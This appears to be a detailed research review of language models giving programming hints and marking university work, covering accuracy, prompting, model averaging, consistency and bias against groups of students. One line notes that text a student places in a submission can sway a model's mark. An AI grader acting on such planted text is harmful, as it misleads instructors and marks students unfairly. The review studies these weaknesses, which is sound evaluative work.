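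On average, the staff estimated that 61% of the feedback was correct, but their estimates ranged from 4% to 100%. Some said that comments referred to the wrong lines, and eight of the 14 who described the tool's drawbacks mentioned incorrect, inconsistent or incomplete feedback. These are impressions from a short session, and the staff did not all test the same programs. Dickey and colleagues conclude that ordinary software should check the rules that have a definite answer and the model should explain them.

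Whether a model gives away the solution depends partly on its instructions. Mihaylova and colleagues review earlier research that includes cases where models gave complete solutions when they had no instructions to withhold them. In their own prompts, they included the sample solution, which helps the model identify the error, but told the model not to quote it or hint at it.

### Hints and test cases in a Massachusetts course

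The fullest evidence on what students do with machine comments comes from *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (Heickal and Lan, 2026), which covers 215 consenting students in an introductory Python course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in autumn 2025. They made 6,693 submissions for 43 problems in 17 weekly lab assignments, and could submit as often as they liked.

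Every student saw which of the instructor's tests a submission had passed. When a submission failed, some students could also receive feedback from GPT-4o mini, either a short hint in plain English about a likely problem, with no code, or a test case (an example input with its expected output) meant to make the program fail. The rest received no AI feedback. The researchers assigned the conditions at random within each lab and changed students' conditions between labs.

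| Condition | Submissions | Chance that the next submission passed more tests |
|---|---|---|
| No AI feedback | 4,067 | 31.4% |
| Generated test case | 1,605 | 32.7% |
| Hint | 1,021 | 34.5% |

Students who had just received a hint were slightly more likely to improve on their next attempt, but the differences between the three conditions could easily have been due to chance.

Over the full series of attempts at a problem, however, students whose first attempt was wrong had 2.33 times the odds of eventually solving it if they received hints rather than no AI feedback. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean that students were 2.33 times as likely to succeed. For example, if 90% of students would solve a problem without hints, 2.33 times the odds would raise the figure to about 95%. Students with hints also reached a correct solution slightly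 faster, with a 9% higher chance of success at any given attempt.

Generated test cases made no clear difference to whether students eventually succeeded, and students who received them may have taken a little longer. Heickal and Lan ran each test case on both the student's program and a correct solution. Only 66% were valid, meaning that the student's program failed and the correct solution passed. In another 24%, the correct solution failed too, so the model had given the wrong expected output. The remaining 10% revealed no fault.

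A student given an invalid test case could waste time trying to make a program produce a wrong answer. The system could have checked each test case against the instructor's correct solution and discarded the invalid ones before showing them to students. Valid test cases were associated with higher pass rates but not with fewer further attempts. Heickal and Lan suggest that beginners often don't know how to use an example to trace a fault, even when the example is correct.

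The evidence on the quality of the hints is weaker. GPT-4.1 reviewed 442 of them and rated 92.5% helpful, 5.4% vague and 2.0% incorrect. It rated none as harmful, and none gave away the solution. No person checked these ratings, and GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as the small model that wrote the hints, so it may miss the same errors. That small model also wrote the test cases, and a third of those failed a check that involved no judgement. Hints may be easier to get right than test cases, but a wrong hint is also more likely to get past a reviewer than a wrong test case is to pass when the code runs.

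Heickal and Lan call all their results associative, meaning hints went with more success but may not have caused it. Students received AI feedback only after a failed submission, so whether they received it depended partly on how they were doing. The group without AI feedback also had four times as many submissions as the group with hints. The study did not compare the hints with an instructor's, and it measured success only on the lab problems.

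### Hints in an online web development course

Mihaylova and colleagues tested whether the form of a comment matters in their GPT-4o trial. For each exercise, the system randomly gave a student no AI feedback or one of three kinds of comment. General comments described up to three problems and how to fix them, single-issue comments described one problem and how to fix it, and diagnostic comments described up to three problems without suggesting fixes. All students also saw the output of the failed tests.

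The team analysed 3,153 cases in which a student solved an exercise within 30 minutes. Compared with students who had no AI feedback, those with single-issue comments took about 19% less time, those with diagnostic comments about 18% less, and those with general comments about 11% less. All three groups also needed fewer attempts, and the reduction was largest, about 18%, for diagnostic comments. Nearly all students eventually solved the exercise, so the proportion who succeeded was much the same with or without AI comments.

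Diagnostic comments worked best in the part of the course that taught technology newer than GPT-4o's training data. This is consistent with the poorly rated comments, some of which suggested out-of-date fixes. A model can often detect that something is wrong with unfamiliar code, but a suggested fix based on an older version misleads the student.

The team kept the system running with newer models. *It's Complicated* (Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues, 2026) covers o3-mini in late 2025, GPT-5 mini from January to May 2026, and GPT-5.5 in June. With o3-mini, students who received a comment on a wrong first attempt had about 29% higher odds of getting the next one right if the comment was single-issue, and 52% higher odds if it was diagnostic. The benefits were less consistent with the later models. With GPT-5 mini, students still needed fewer attempts, but those with diagnostic comments took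 longer to reach a solution than those with no AI feedback.

The decline does not show that newer models write worse comments, because the students, the prompts and the rules for receiving feedback also changed between the three periods. In the first period, the system assigned comments at random while the feedback was active. From January 2026, students chose whether to switch the feedback on, so the groups may have differed from the start.

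Longer comments were associated with worse results. For every additional 205 characters or so, the odds that the next submission was correct fell by about half, and students who eventually solved the exercise needed about 21% more attempts. Students may struggle to find the important point in a long message. But a program with more faults will probably also get a longer comment and take longer to fix, so shortening comments might not help. The researchers suggest testing a length limit in an experiment.

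### Final-project exercises without hints

Faster progress on an exercise with hints doesn't show that students can do better without them. Mihaylova and colleagues looked at this in the web development course, where students also built a larger application in steps as a final project. They examined project steps on which students saw their test results but received no AI comments. The analysis covered students who had worked through most of the course between January and May 2026.

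Students solved 95.6% of the project steps when they had earlier received an AI comment on an ordinary exercise in the same part of the course, and 98.1% when they had not. The share of unsolved steps was thus more than twice as high after AI comments (4.4% against 1.9%). When students did solve a step, they needed about the same number of attempts and the same time in both cases.

Reliance on hints could produce this result if it gives students less practice in finding their own mistakes. But the system commented only on wrong submissions, and only for students who had switched the feedback on, so the students who received comments were probably already struggling more. There is some evidence for this. On project steps they began before receiving any AI comment, students who later received one needed a median of 1.5 attempts, compared with 1.0 for students who never did. The researchers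 consider this kind of selection plausible but say their data can't establish the cause.

An earlier classroom experiment by Pankiewicz and Baker (2023), summarised by Mihaylova and colleagues, also had mixed results. Students with access to GPT-generated hints did better on the tasks that offered them. On eight later tasks without hints, the same students solved the tasks faster but had a lower success rate at first, and that gap narrowed as they made more attempts.

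All of these studies measure whether students got programs to work, but a student can fix a program by following a hint without understanding the fault. Fewer studies test learning directly. Mihaylova and colleagues cite one by Bassner, Lottner and Krusche (2025), which randomly assigned students to an AI tutor designed for the course, a general chatbot or no AI help. It found no significant difference in how much students learned, but with 33 participants it could have detected only a very large difference.

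## What changes the mark a model gives?

The mark a model gives an essay depends partly on how the grading is set up. The wording of the prompt, the choice of model and any later adjustment of the marks can each move a mark by several points. Instructors can vary these choices to try to reduce a model's errors, and researchers have tested most of the obvious options on university work.

### Rewriting the prompt

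The psychology study at three British universities contains the most systematic test of prompts. Corsi and colleagues tried all 27 combinations of rubric, usual spread of marks and way of marking on each of the three models, using 146 of the assignments they had set aside for choosing prompts. They ranked the prompts by root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared gap between machine and human marks. RMSE gives large errors more weight than mean absolute error (MAE) does.

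In the table, the three middle rows give the change in MAE, in points, so a negative number means that the addition helped.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE, best to worst prompt | 10.5–11.7 | 8.6–11.9 | 8.8–9.5 |
| Full rubric instead of none | +0.06 | +1.26 | +0.02 |
| Usual spread of marks added | −0.46 | −0.48 | +0.01 |
| Warning about mark compression added | +0.21 | +0.25 | +0.04 |
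| Best prompt: rubric | None | None | Summary of grade boundaries |
| Best prompt: spread of marks | Included | Included | Included, with warning |
| Best prompt: way of marking | Band first, then mark | Criterion by criterion | Criterion by criterion |

The full rubric did not help any model and made Gemini clearly worse. Information about the usual spread of marks brought Claude and Gemini about half a point closer to the human marks, a small gain given their typical errors of five to eight points. It lowered GPT-5.4's marks, which were already too low on average, by 0.9 points without making them more accurate. Warning the models that language models tend to compress marks did not help any of them, and the increase in error was statistically reliable only for Claude.

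Choosing the degree band before the mark worked well for Claude, while every change made little difference to GPT-5.4. Because the prompts told the models to weigh the criteria or bands internally and return only the result, the experiment does not show whether a model marks better when it first writes out its comments on each criterion.

Prompts that worked well at one university often did not at another. The best prompt at an individual university matched the model's overall best prompt in only two of nine cases. Gemini's overall best prompt, which had no rubric, ranked 18th out of 27 at Cambridge, where the best prompt included the full rubric.

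Some of this instability is probably chance. The comparison used only 27 assignments from Cambridge and 32 from Nottingham, and the prompts' results with GPT-5.4 differed so little that a new sample would probably reorder them. The overall results are also weighted towards Manchester Metropolitan, which supplied 87 of the 146 assignments. The experiment shows that a trial on thirty essays is too small to identify the best prompt, but it is weaker evidence that the best prompt differs between universities.

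### When a detailed rubric helps

Rubrics seem to matter more when a marker can check an answer against a list. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) compared how four models and three expert instructors graded exam questions about operating a computer with typed commands. Rubric quality affected agreement more than which company made the model. The best combination, Gemini 3.0 Pro with a rubric, reached an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.89 with the instructors. Agreement fell as the questions moved from recall to more demanding thinking.

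Zhang, Boey and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating large language models for criterion-based grading from agreement to consistency*, found that even free models could apply detailed criteria given in the prompt.

A rubric for a Linux command can list the options that the command must include, but the full version of a vaguely worded essay rubric may add length without making the boundaries between marks much clearer. The added length may itself be a problem for some models. Baumartz and colleagues describe a study by Yoshida that tested three rubrics of increasing detail on English-test essays. More detail raised agreement slightly for three models, though the gains were too small to distinguish from chance. It did not raise agreement for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and Yoshida suspected that the longer prompt was the reason.

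Huynh and colleagues (2026), as summarised in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), reached a similar conclusion from tests on essay scoring and other tasks. Representative examples, added context and a separate request for each criterion tended to bring a model's marks closer to those of human markers, while a more complex rubric tended to move them further away.

The marking scale also matters. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* found that models agreed with people most closely on a scale from 0 to 5. The tests used general collections of tasks, not coursework, so they do not show that a British university would get better degree marks by having a model mark out of five and converting the result. The 0–100 scale is also coarser than it looks, since all three universities in the psychology study allowed only 62, 65 and 68 within the 2:1 band.

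The submission is part of the prompt too, and text that a student places in it can sway the mark.

### Averaging several models

Averaging the marks from several models relies on the same principle as second marking. If one marker is three points too generous and another three points too strict, their average is right. Averaging works this way only if the errors are independent, meaning that you can't predict one marker's error from another's.

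For three models whose errors are about equally large, with a correlation of *r* between any two of them, the effect of averaging is:

**Error of the average ÷ error of one model = √((1 + 2r) ÷ 3)**

Averaging cuts the error by 42% if the models' errors are independent (*r* = 0), but doesn't reduce it if the errors are identical (*r* = 1). In the psychology study, the correlations between the models' errors were 0.90 to 0.93, for which the formula predicts a cut of about 3%. The observed cut was about that size, as the three models had RMSEs of 9.5 to 9.6 points across all the test assignments and the average of their marks had an RMSE of 9.3.

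All three models also erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, marking too low on 43.3% and too high on 20.1%. If their errors had been independent, they would have done so on only 18.8%.

These figures exaggerate how far the models share mistakes, because the study had only one human mark per assignment. If a marker gave an essay five points too many, all three models would seem to have marked it too low. Yet even among assignments with the same human mark, the correlation between the models' errors was 0.74 to 0.78. Some of that correlation could come from real differences in quality that the human markers missed. This is unlikely to explain all of it, because the models agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed with the human marks least.

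If an instructor asks a second model to check the first, agreement between the two is therefore little reassurance that the mark is right. The models' confidence ratings did not help identify unreliable marks either, because each model gave nearly the same rating to every essay.

More elaborate ways of combining the marks did no better than a plain average. Giving more weight to the models that had been more accurate in the trial produced almost the same results. Taking the median of the three marks did worse, as did choosing the mark that the three models together rated most probable. The plain average is still useful in practice because the best single model differed between universities, and the average came close to the best model at each university without anyone having to identify it.

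Baumartz and colleagues cite a finding by Weidmann and colleagues that combining models was not enough in itself, but pairing two with opposing biases improved the results. The psychology study had no such pair, since all three models marked too low on average and compressed the marks into a narrower range.

*Agreement Without Alignment* tested a procedure that clarifies a rubric without using any human marks. Models then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with human markers did not improve.

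### Replacing one of several human raters

Baumartz and colleagues report a much more encouraging result. A model could replace one human rater on 91 of 103 criteria without lowering the group's agreement. This figure comes from replacing one person with one model, not from averaging several models' marks, although the paper's title refers to ensembles.

The students searched the web and then wrote a short answer, such as arguments for and against using personalised nudges to save energy, or a diagnosis for a climber with breathing problems on Mount Everest. The researchers replaced one human rater's ratings at a time with a model's and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and works with any number of raters. They tested 15 open-weight models in 523 combinations of model, prompt and task.

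A criterion counted towards the 91 if at least one combination could replace at least one rater without lowering agreement. Baumartz and colleagues tried about 200 replacements per criterion on average, and only 14.6% of all the replacements met that standard. With so many attempts, some will succeed by luck. They also selected the successful combinations on the same answers they used to evaluate them, and they describe the 91 as an upper bound. Corsi and colleagues chose each model's prompt on one set of assignments and reported its accuracy on another, which is closer to what a university would experience.

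Combinations were less likely to pass a second test by luck. It checks whether a model matches the remaining raters about as well as the person it replaces, with some allowance for the model's lower cost. About 42% of the combinations passed, and for 90 of the 103 criteria at least one combination passed.

The task was also easier for a model because nearly all the criteria were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the student had named the most likely diagnosis. A model cannot cluster its marks in the middle when the only options are yes and no, though it can lean towards the more common answer. One criterion asked whether the student had made a serious attempt, and human raters answered no about 6% of the time. On seven of the eight tasks, the models answered yes to this question for every student.

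The raters were also easier to replace because they agreed little with one another. Both studies found that no prompt worked best everywhere. The best prompts for economics often included a transcript of the human raters' training meeting, while those for medicine more often covered one criterion at a time. Models trained specially on medical or economic text had no apparent advantage.

### Correcting the marks afterwards

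If a model is consistently too strict, an instructor can add the same number of points to every mark. Corsi and colleagues estimated this number for each model from 153 set-aside assignments and applied it to the other 608. Claude, the strictest model, needed 3.9 extra points. Its MAE fell from 7.4 to 6.7 points, and its quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) rose from 0.39 to 0.46. GPT-5.4's MAE fell by a little under 0.4 points, and Gemini, whose average mark was already close to right, did not reliably improve.

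Adding the same number of points to every mark cannot correct a model's marking for every kind of work. At Manchester Metropolitan, the three models' average mark was 6.0 points too low on research and laboratory reports but 1.4 points too low on coursework essays. Adding 2.7 points, the average shortfall across all the work there, would leave the reports more than three points too low and make the essay marks slightly too high.

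Adding a constant also does not change mark compression. To make the marks vary as much as the human marks, the team multiplied each mark's distance from their average by 1.4 to 2.1, depending on the university. Claude's QWK rose further, to 0.49, but its MAE rose to 7.6 points, slightly worse than with no correction.

Stretching a model's marks away from their average magnifies its errors along with the real differences between essays. Suppose an instructor gives two essays 65 each, and a model gives them 59 and 64. Doubling each mark's distance from an average of 61 turns these into 57 and 67. The model's average error on the two essays rises from 3.5 points to 5, and the gap between them grows from 5 points to 10.

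More generally, stretching the marks reduces accuracy because a grader with limited information makes smaller errors on average by staying close to the middle. The spread that minimises squared error is the human spread multiplied by the correlation between the grader's marks and the human marks. At Manchester Metropolitan the correlation was about 0.4, and the averaged machine marks already had about half the human spread, which is wider than this best spread. A mild stretch would probably reduce the error only at Cambridge, where the correlation was nearly 0.7.

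A university therefore has to choose between marks that are closer on average and marks that give excellent and failing work a chance of reaching the right band. Neither correction changes the model's ranking of the essays, so a student whom the model has placed below a weaker classmate stays there.

### Adding marked examples

Marked examples might show a model what a rubric leaves out, such as what an answer worth 58 looks like on a particular question. Corsi and colleagues used none because they wanted to test the model as most lecturers would use it. They also cite earlier work on language models in which reordering the same examples moved accuracy from nearly the best possible to nearly chance.

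The evidence from grading on whether examples help is mixed but mildly positive. *Evaluating Various Large Language Models' Scoring Characteristics of Open-Ended Responses and Essays* compared ChatGPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek with human instructors. Giving the models one example of middling quality consistently brought their scores closer to the instructors', across models and assignments. Other ways of choosing examples had variable results. The middling example may show the model where the centre of the local scale lies, which would correct its general strictness or generosity but not necessarily the compression of its scores.

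Adding more examples to a prompt may not do much to improve a model's agreement with human graders. Sidali, Soret and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between the number of examples and this agreement in *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading*. They gave one to ten examples per question, which were correct answers rather than marked student answers. They found no clear link, but there were only 12 questions. For Claude Sonnet 4, the results were compatible with anything from a slight harm to a strong benefit.

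### Running the same model again

Averaging repeated runs can remove random variation, but Corsi and colleagues found little of it with the temperature set to zero. They had each model mark 165 assignments five times. Gemini placed 99% of them in the same degree band on every run, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 87%. The compression and the strictness persisted across all five runs.

Sidali and colleagues used the default settings, as a lecturer typing into a chatbot would, and found larger differences between models. They studied 902 short answers from liver and digestive medicine exams at Sorbonne University. Three doctors each marked every answer as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers compared six models' marks with the doctors' majority mark.

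| Model | QWK with the doctors' majority mark | QWK between the model's two runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.29 and 0.31 | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.54 (one run) | – |
| o3 | 0.82 and 0.89 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 0.77 and 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Mistral Pro | 0.63 and 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 and 0.90 | 0.93 |

When the doctors marked the same answers again three months later, their QWKs with their own earlier marks were 0.85, 0.90 and 0.98, so Claude was about as consistent as a doctor. Mistral Pro's second set of marks agreed only loosely with its first. A lecturer who tried Mistral Pro only once would not see this inconsistency.

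### Choosing a newer or different model

The same table shows how much the choice of model can matter on short factual answers. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o agreed poorly with the doctors' majority mark and o3 agreed closely, although the newer GPT-5 did slightly worse than o3. The best models came near the 0.90 to 0.92 agreement between pairs of doctors, but the majority mark is an easier target than one doctor's marks.

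Four of the five questions on which the doctors agreed least were also among the worst for o3 and Claude. Sidali and colleagues suspect that these questions were imprecise or lacked clear marking guidance, problems that a better model would not fix.

Gains are smaller on longer, more open-ended work. On the British bioscience essays, GPT-5.1 Instant did no better than GPT-4o. *Evaluating large language models for AI-assisted grading* (Saez, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on 110 student notebooks from a data analytics course at the University Carlos III of Madrid. A notebook combines code, results and written explanation, and students could choose their own approach. The models, all now old, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 and 3.3, and DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

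DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the instructors' marks overall. Its average marks were 57 and 69 out of 100 on the two assignments, against the instructors' 55 and 67, and the differences were not statistically significant. On individual notebooks, however, it was off by an average of 19 points. The instructors' marks varied much more than the models' did, with standard deviations of 23 to 24 points against 4 to 10. If the instructors' marks were roughly bell-shaped, giving every notebook the class average would also have produced an average error of about 19 points.

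The models other than DeepSeek-R1 were mostly too generous, especially on the first assignment, where their averages were 12 to 21 points above the instructors'. Llama 3.3 was hardly more accurate than Llama 3.1. Two instructors reviewed 243 of the machine evaluations, most of them chosen because the marks differed widely. They judged that DeepSeek-R1 had missed a minor but important mistake in 31% of its cases, compared with 63% to 70% for the other models. In one notebook, a student had handled dates and decimals incorrectly, which invalidated the analysis. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the dates but not the consequences, and gave the notebook 42 points more than the instructor did.

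The model can also change without the instructor choosing it, because companies update the models behind their products. Corsi and colleagues warn that such updates can alter marks silently, and advise universities to repeat their own tests whenever the model changes.

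## Do machine graders disadvantage particular students?

Group bias is a difference in marks or comments tied to who the student is or how they write, rather than to the quality being assessed. It differs from a model's tendency to pull every mark towards the middle, which happens whoever wrote the work. Group bias can be easy to miss in overall agreement figures. If a tenth of a class are international students and a model marks each of them five points too low, the mean signed error for the whole class shifts by only half a point.

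University studies of accuracy offer little evidence on whether machine graders disadvantage particular students, because researchers usually remove or do not collect the demographic data needed to check. Corsi and colleagues de-identified the British psychology assignments before any model marked them. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), a study of two university computer-science exams, collected no demographic data. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026), on reports from graduate software engineering courses, leaves gender to future work. Anonymity protects students, but it also prevents researchers from comparing marks between groups. Most of the evidence therefore comes from school essays, language tests and answers that researchers wrote themselves.

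### What each kind of study can prove

In a label experiment, researchers submit the same essay twice and change only a detail about the student, such as the name, race or school. The work is identical, so any consistent difference in marks must come from the label. The test needs many essays because a model can give the same essay two different marks by chance. The results apply only when the model receives information about the student, so they do not cover work that lecturers submit anonymously.

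A rewriting experiment changes an essay's wording, for instance from formal English to slang, and tries to keep the content the same. It tests for a bias that anonymous grading can't rule out, because removing names doesn't hide how a student writes. But rewording an essay can blur its argument, so the content may not stay the same. And if the rubric gives marks for clear academic writing, a lower mark for the slang version follows the rubric and isn't bias.

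In a matched comparison, researchers take real work that received the same human mark but came from students in different groups, and check whether the machine marks differ. This is the only one of these designs that measures what happens to real students' writing, but it relies on the human mark being exact and fair.

Random error in the human marks is enough to produce a gap. Suppose home students on a course average 65 and international students average 60, and two markers' marks correlate at 0.7 within each group. Now take home and international students who all received 62. The home students are below their group's average, partly through bad luck in the marking, and their true marks will average 62.9. The international students are above theirs, partly through good luck, and their true marks will average 61.4. A perfect grader would give the home students 1.5 points more. With *r* for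 the correlation between two markers:

**Apparent gap = (1 − r) × difference between the groups' average marks**

Comparing machine marks with human marks can also miss bias. If human markers and the machine both give international students three points too few, the two sets of marks agree and the comparison shows no bias.

### Changing the label on identical work

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a paper on automated scoring of short answers, includes a simple experiment with racial labels. The researchers gave ChatGPT one American third-grader's essay, describing the pupil as "White" in one prompt and "Black" in the other. The "White" pupil got a higher score and different comments. One essay isn't enough to separate the effect of the label from random variation, and the researchers offer the result as a demonstration.

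*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of 70 studies, describes an experiment by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave identical eighth-grade writing lower scores when the prompt suggested that the pupil had a low income or went to a weak school. The order of the information in the prompt also made a difference. The result shows that such labels can affect scores, but not how large the effect is with current models.

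Demographic labels don't always lower a student's rating. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) studied advice about students rather than grading, and had models rate descriptions of students for purposes such as college counselling and gifted programmes. In college counselling, models rated sparse descriptions of African American girls 0.37 points higher than the same descriptions of "a student", although research finds that human staff tend to underestimate African American students. When the description was negative but vague, models rated nearly every group higher than the unlabelled student.

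Researchers at the University of Zurich found that models judged identical texts differently once the prompt named a source, with a strong bias against Chinese authors, according to UZH's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias – Until Source Is Revealed*. The texts were not student work, but a lecturer who pastes in an essay with the student's name at the top may be giving the model a similar cue.

Identifying details are the easiest source of group bias to remove, because staff can delete names, student numbers and cover sheets before a model receives the work, as the British psychology team did. It is harder to determine what a model can infer about a student from the writing itself.

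### Guessing the writer from the text

Kwako and Ormerod (2024) trained XLNet, an older language model, to score school essays and found evidence that its internal calculations reflected demographic differences between the writers, though its only task was scoring. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) summarise that study and report asking GPT-4o directly about students' demographics.

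The study used 5,592 argumentative essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12, roughly ages 11 to 18. In separate sessions, GPT-4o judged whether the writer was a native English speaker, judged whether the writer was male or female, and scored the essay from 1 to 6. It could answer "uncertain" to the two questions about the writer.

GPT-4o gave a definite answer about the writer's first language for 99% of the essays, and about 82% of those answers were right. Calling every pupil a native speaker would have been right more often, because 90% of them were. GPT-4o did worse than that rule on five of the six essay topics. On the sixth, distance learning, a quarter of the writers were non-native speakers, and GPT-4o was right 86% of the time, compared with 75% for the rule. So GPT-4o can detect something about first language, but its overall accuracy is a poor measure of how much. It gave a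 definite answer about gender for only 8% of essays, and 92% of those answers were correct.

Yang and colleagues compared the errors in GPT-4o's scores. Among pupils whose first language GPT-4o had identified correctly, the average error was 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones. Among the rest, it was 0.04 points larger for native writers. The pattern varied between topics, and five of the six topics had no more than 60 non-native writers. Gender gaps were small, at about 0.06 points.

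GPT-4o guessed whether pupils were non-native speakers and scored their essays in separate sessions, so its stated guesses could not have affected the scores. Essays that are easy to recognise as non-native probably contain more language errors, which may also make them harder to score accurately. Less accurate marking doesn't necessarily mean lower marks, since models often mark weak essays too high.

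Other studies found little or no difference between groups. Yancey and colleagues (2023) found that the accuracy of GPT-4's scores for English learners' short essays did not vary significantly with gender or first language. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) compared how models scored arguments, letters, commentaries and suggestions. With one exception, the models' scoring errors were similar for Asian and non-Asian writers and for older and younger ones. For some models, the differences between groups reached 5% on commentaries and suggestions, which the researchers consider mild.

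### Changing the wording

In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) used answers they had written themselves, not students' work. They wrote a correct, formal answer to each of 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, Python programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer in three versions, making 180 in all: one with grammar and spelling errors, one in informal language, and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. The informal version of one algebra answer began "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides", and the non-native version included "2x is becoming 8".

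Two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, marked the originals and the rewrites from 1 to 10. Their prompt included an instruction not to penalise grammar, spelling, writing style or informal language. The table shows the average number of points an essay lost after each kind of rewriting.

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
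| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar and spelling errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six differences were statistically significant. In mathematics and programming, the effects were mostly close to zero. The one significant exception was non-native phrasing in mathematics, which Qwen scored 0.40 points lower.

The result for mathematics and programming is reassuring, but only for correct answers. Both models gave nearly full marks to most of the mathematics answers, however the researchers had phrased them. The experiment did not include half-right answers, where a marker has more room for judgement and awkward wording might affect whether the student seems to have understood the method.

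The essay result is harder to interpret because an essay's argument depends much more on its wording than an algebra solution does. A reader can confirm that the slang version of a solution contains the same steps, but a casual rewrite of an essay may lose a qualification or a link between two claims. Jadhav and colleagues gave each question one human mark for content, so they did not check whether a person who read only the rewritten essays would also have marked them down. Their imitation of non-native English may also be more extreme than what university students write.

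Even so, the models did not fully follow the prompt. Spelling mistakes and missing articles seldom alter an argument, yet they still lowered the marks. This matters for students with dyslexia, because some British universities ask markers to overlook their spelling and grammar. An instructor who gives a model the same instruction can't assume that it will work fully. The informal rewrites are less useful for judging how models treat dialect, because they used slang and text-message spelling, whereas a dialect such as African American English has its own grammatical rules.

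Some of these deductions would be legitimate if a university wanted to mark the quality of writing. They are a problem when the rubric assesses knowledge but the model also rewards polish. Corsi and colleagues found that surface features predict machine marks better than they predict human marks. They too are concerned that rewarding these features, which vary with language background and educational history, would shift marks between groups for reasons unrelated to attainment.

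### Real essays from eleven language backgrounds

The largest matched comparison is *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026). It uses all 12,100 essays in the TOEFL11 collection, written in 2006 and 2007 for an English test that university applicants take. The collection has 1,100 essays from speakers of each of 11 first languages. Trained raters scored the essays out of 5, but the public data include only a low, medium or high band.

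Gayed fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, on 480 human-scored TOEFL essays and tested it on others. The model put 78% of the test essays in the same band as the human raters, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.70. But within every band, it gave higher scores to some language groups than to others, and the order of the groups was almost the same each time.

Gayed expresses each group's offset in standard deviations from the average score for the band. German writers had the largest positive offset (+0.55), followed by French (+0.32), Hindi (+0.29) and Spanish (+0.11) writers. Turkish and Italian writers were at the average. Telugu (−0.10), Chinese (−0.23), Arabic (−0.24), Japanese (−0.34) and Korean (−0.34) writers were below it.

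The offset could decide the band for an applicant near a boundary. Of the essays that the raters put in the high band, the model also put 86% of those by German speakers there, but 52% of those by Japanese speakers, and it moved the remaining Japanese speakers' essays down to medium. Of the essays that the raters put in the low band, the model moved up 52% of those by speakers of the four European languages and 34% of those by Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers.

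The make-up of the 480 training essays does not explain the pattern. Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers of them (56 and 52), but their offsets went in opposite directions. Chinese speakers had written the most, 83, and still had a negative offset. An independent result also suggests that the pattern comes from something in the writing rather than from Gemma. Liu, Qi and Lu (2025), whom Gayed cites, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on essays from the same collection and found that it overrated German writers more than French, Spanish or Chinese ones.

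This gap could reflect differences in essay quality within each band rather than bias. Each band covers a range of scores, so a medium essay could have earned 2.5 or 3.5. The raters put 61% of German essays in the high band and 17% of Japanese ones, so a medium essay by a German writer is more likely to have just missed the high band. A model that scored it above a typical Japanese medium essay could be right. Random error in the raters' scores would widen the gap further, as in the example of the home and international students.

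The published band counts allow a rough estimate of how much these two effects could explain. If scores were roughly bell-shaped, the essays by European-language writers averaged about 3.6 and those by East Asian writers about 3.1. If two independent sets of human scores would also correlate at 0.75 within each group, a perfect grader would produce the gaps in the last column.

| Human band | Gap in Gemma's scores, European minus East Asian | Gap a perfect grader would produce |
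|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | about 0.14 |
| Medium | 0.33 | about 0.19 |
| High | 0.30 | about 0.27 |

On these assumptions, real differences in quality would explain nearly all of the gap among high-scoring essays and around three-fifths of it among the others. The lower the correlation between human scores, the more of the gap these differences would explain. Gayed concludes that the data can't separate bias from real differences, and that doing so would require the raters' original scores or a second independent rating of some of the essays.

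### Comments that change with the student's description

Most of the evidence on comments comes from label experiments. *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) used 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like shape on Mars is a natural landform. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama) commented on every essay several times, each time with a different description of the writer. The prompt asked for feedback that would best address the student's needs. The researchers identified the words that appeared significantly more often with one description than with another.

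When the prompt described the pupil as an English-language learner, the comments dealt more with spelling, verb tense and vocabulary, and less with evidence, reasoning and counterarguments. Pupils described as Hispanic also received more comments on their English, although the prompt mentioned no language difficulty. Comments for pupils described as Black more often praised the writing as powerful and referred to personal experience. One such pupil received a suggestion from GPT-3.5 to consider what community service could do for "young Black leaders". Pupils described as white received more advice on structure and evidence. A pupil described as Asian received a comment from GPT-4o that capitalising "I" would show self-respect.

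The comments also changed with the pupil's gender, disability and motivation. Girls received more affectionate language and more encouragement to write with empathy, while boys got more requests for evidence and reasons. For pupils with a learning disability, the comments used simpler words and recommended shorter sentences. Pupils described as unmotivated got enthusiastic comments, while those described as motivated got precise criticism.

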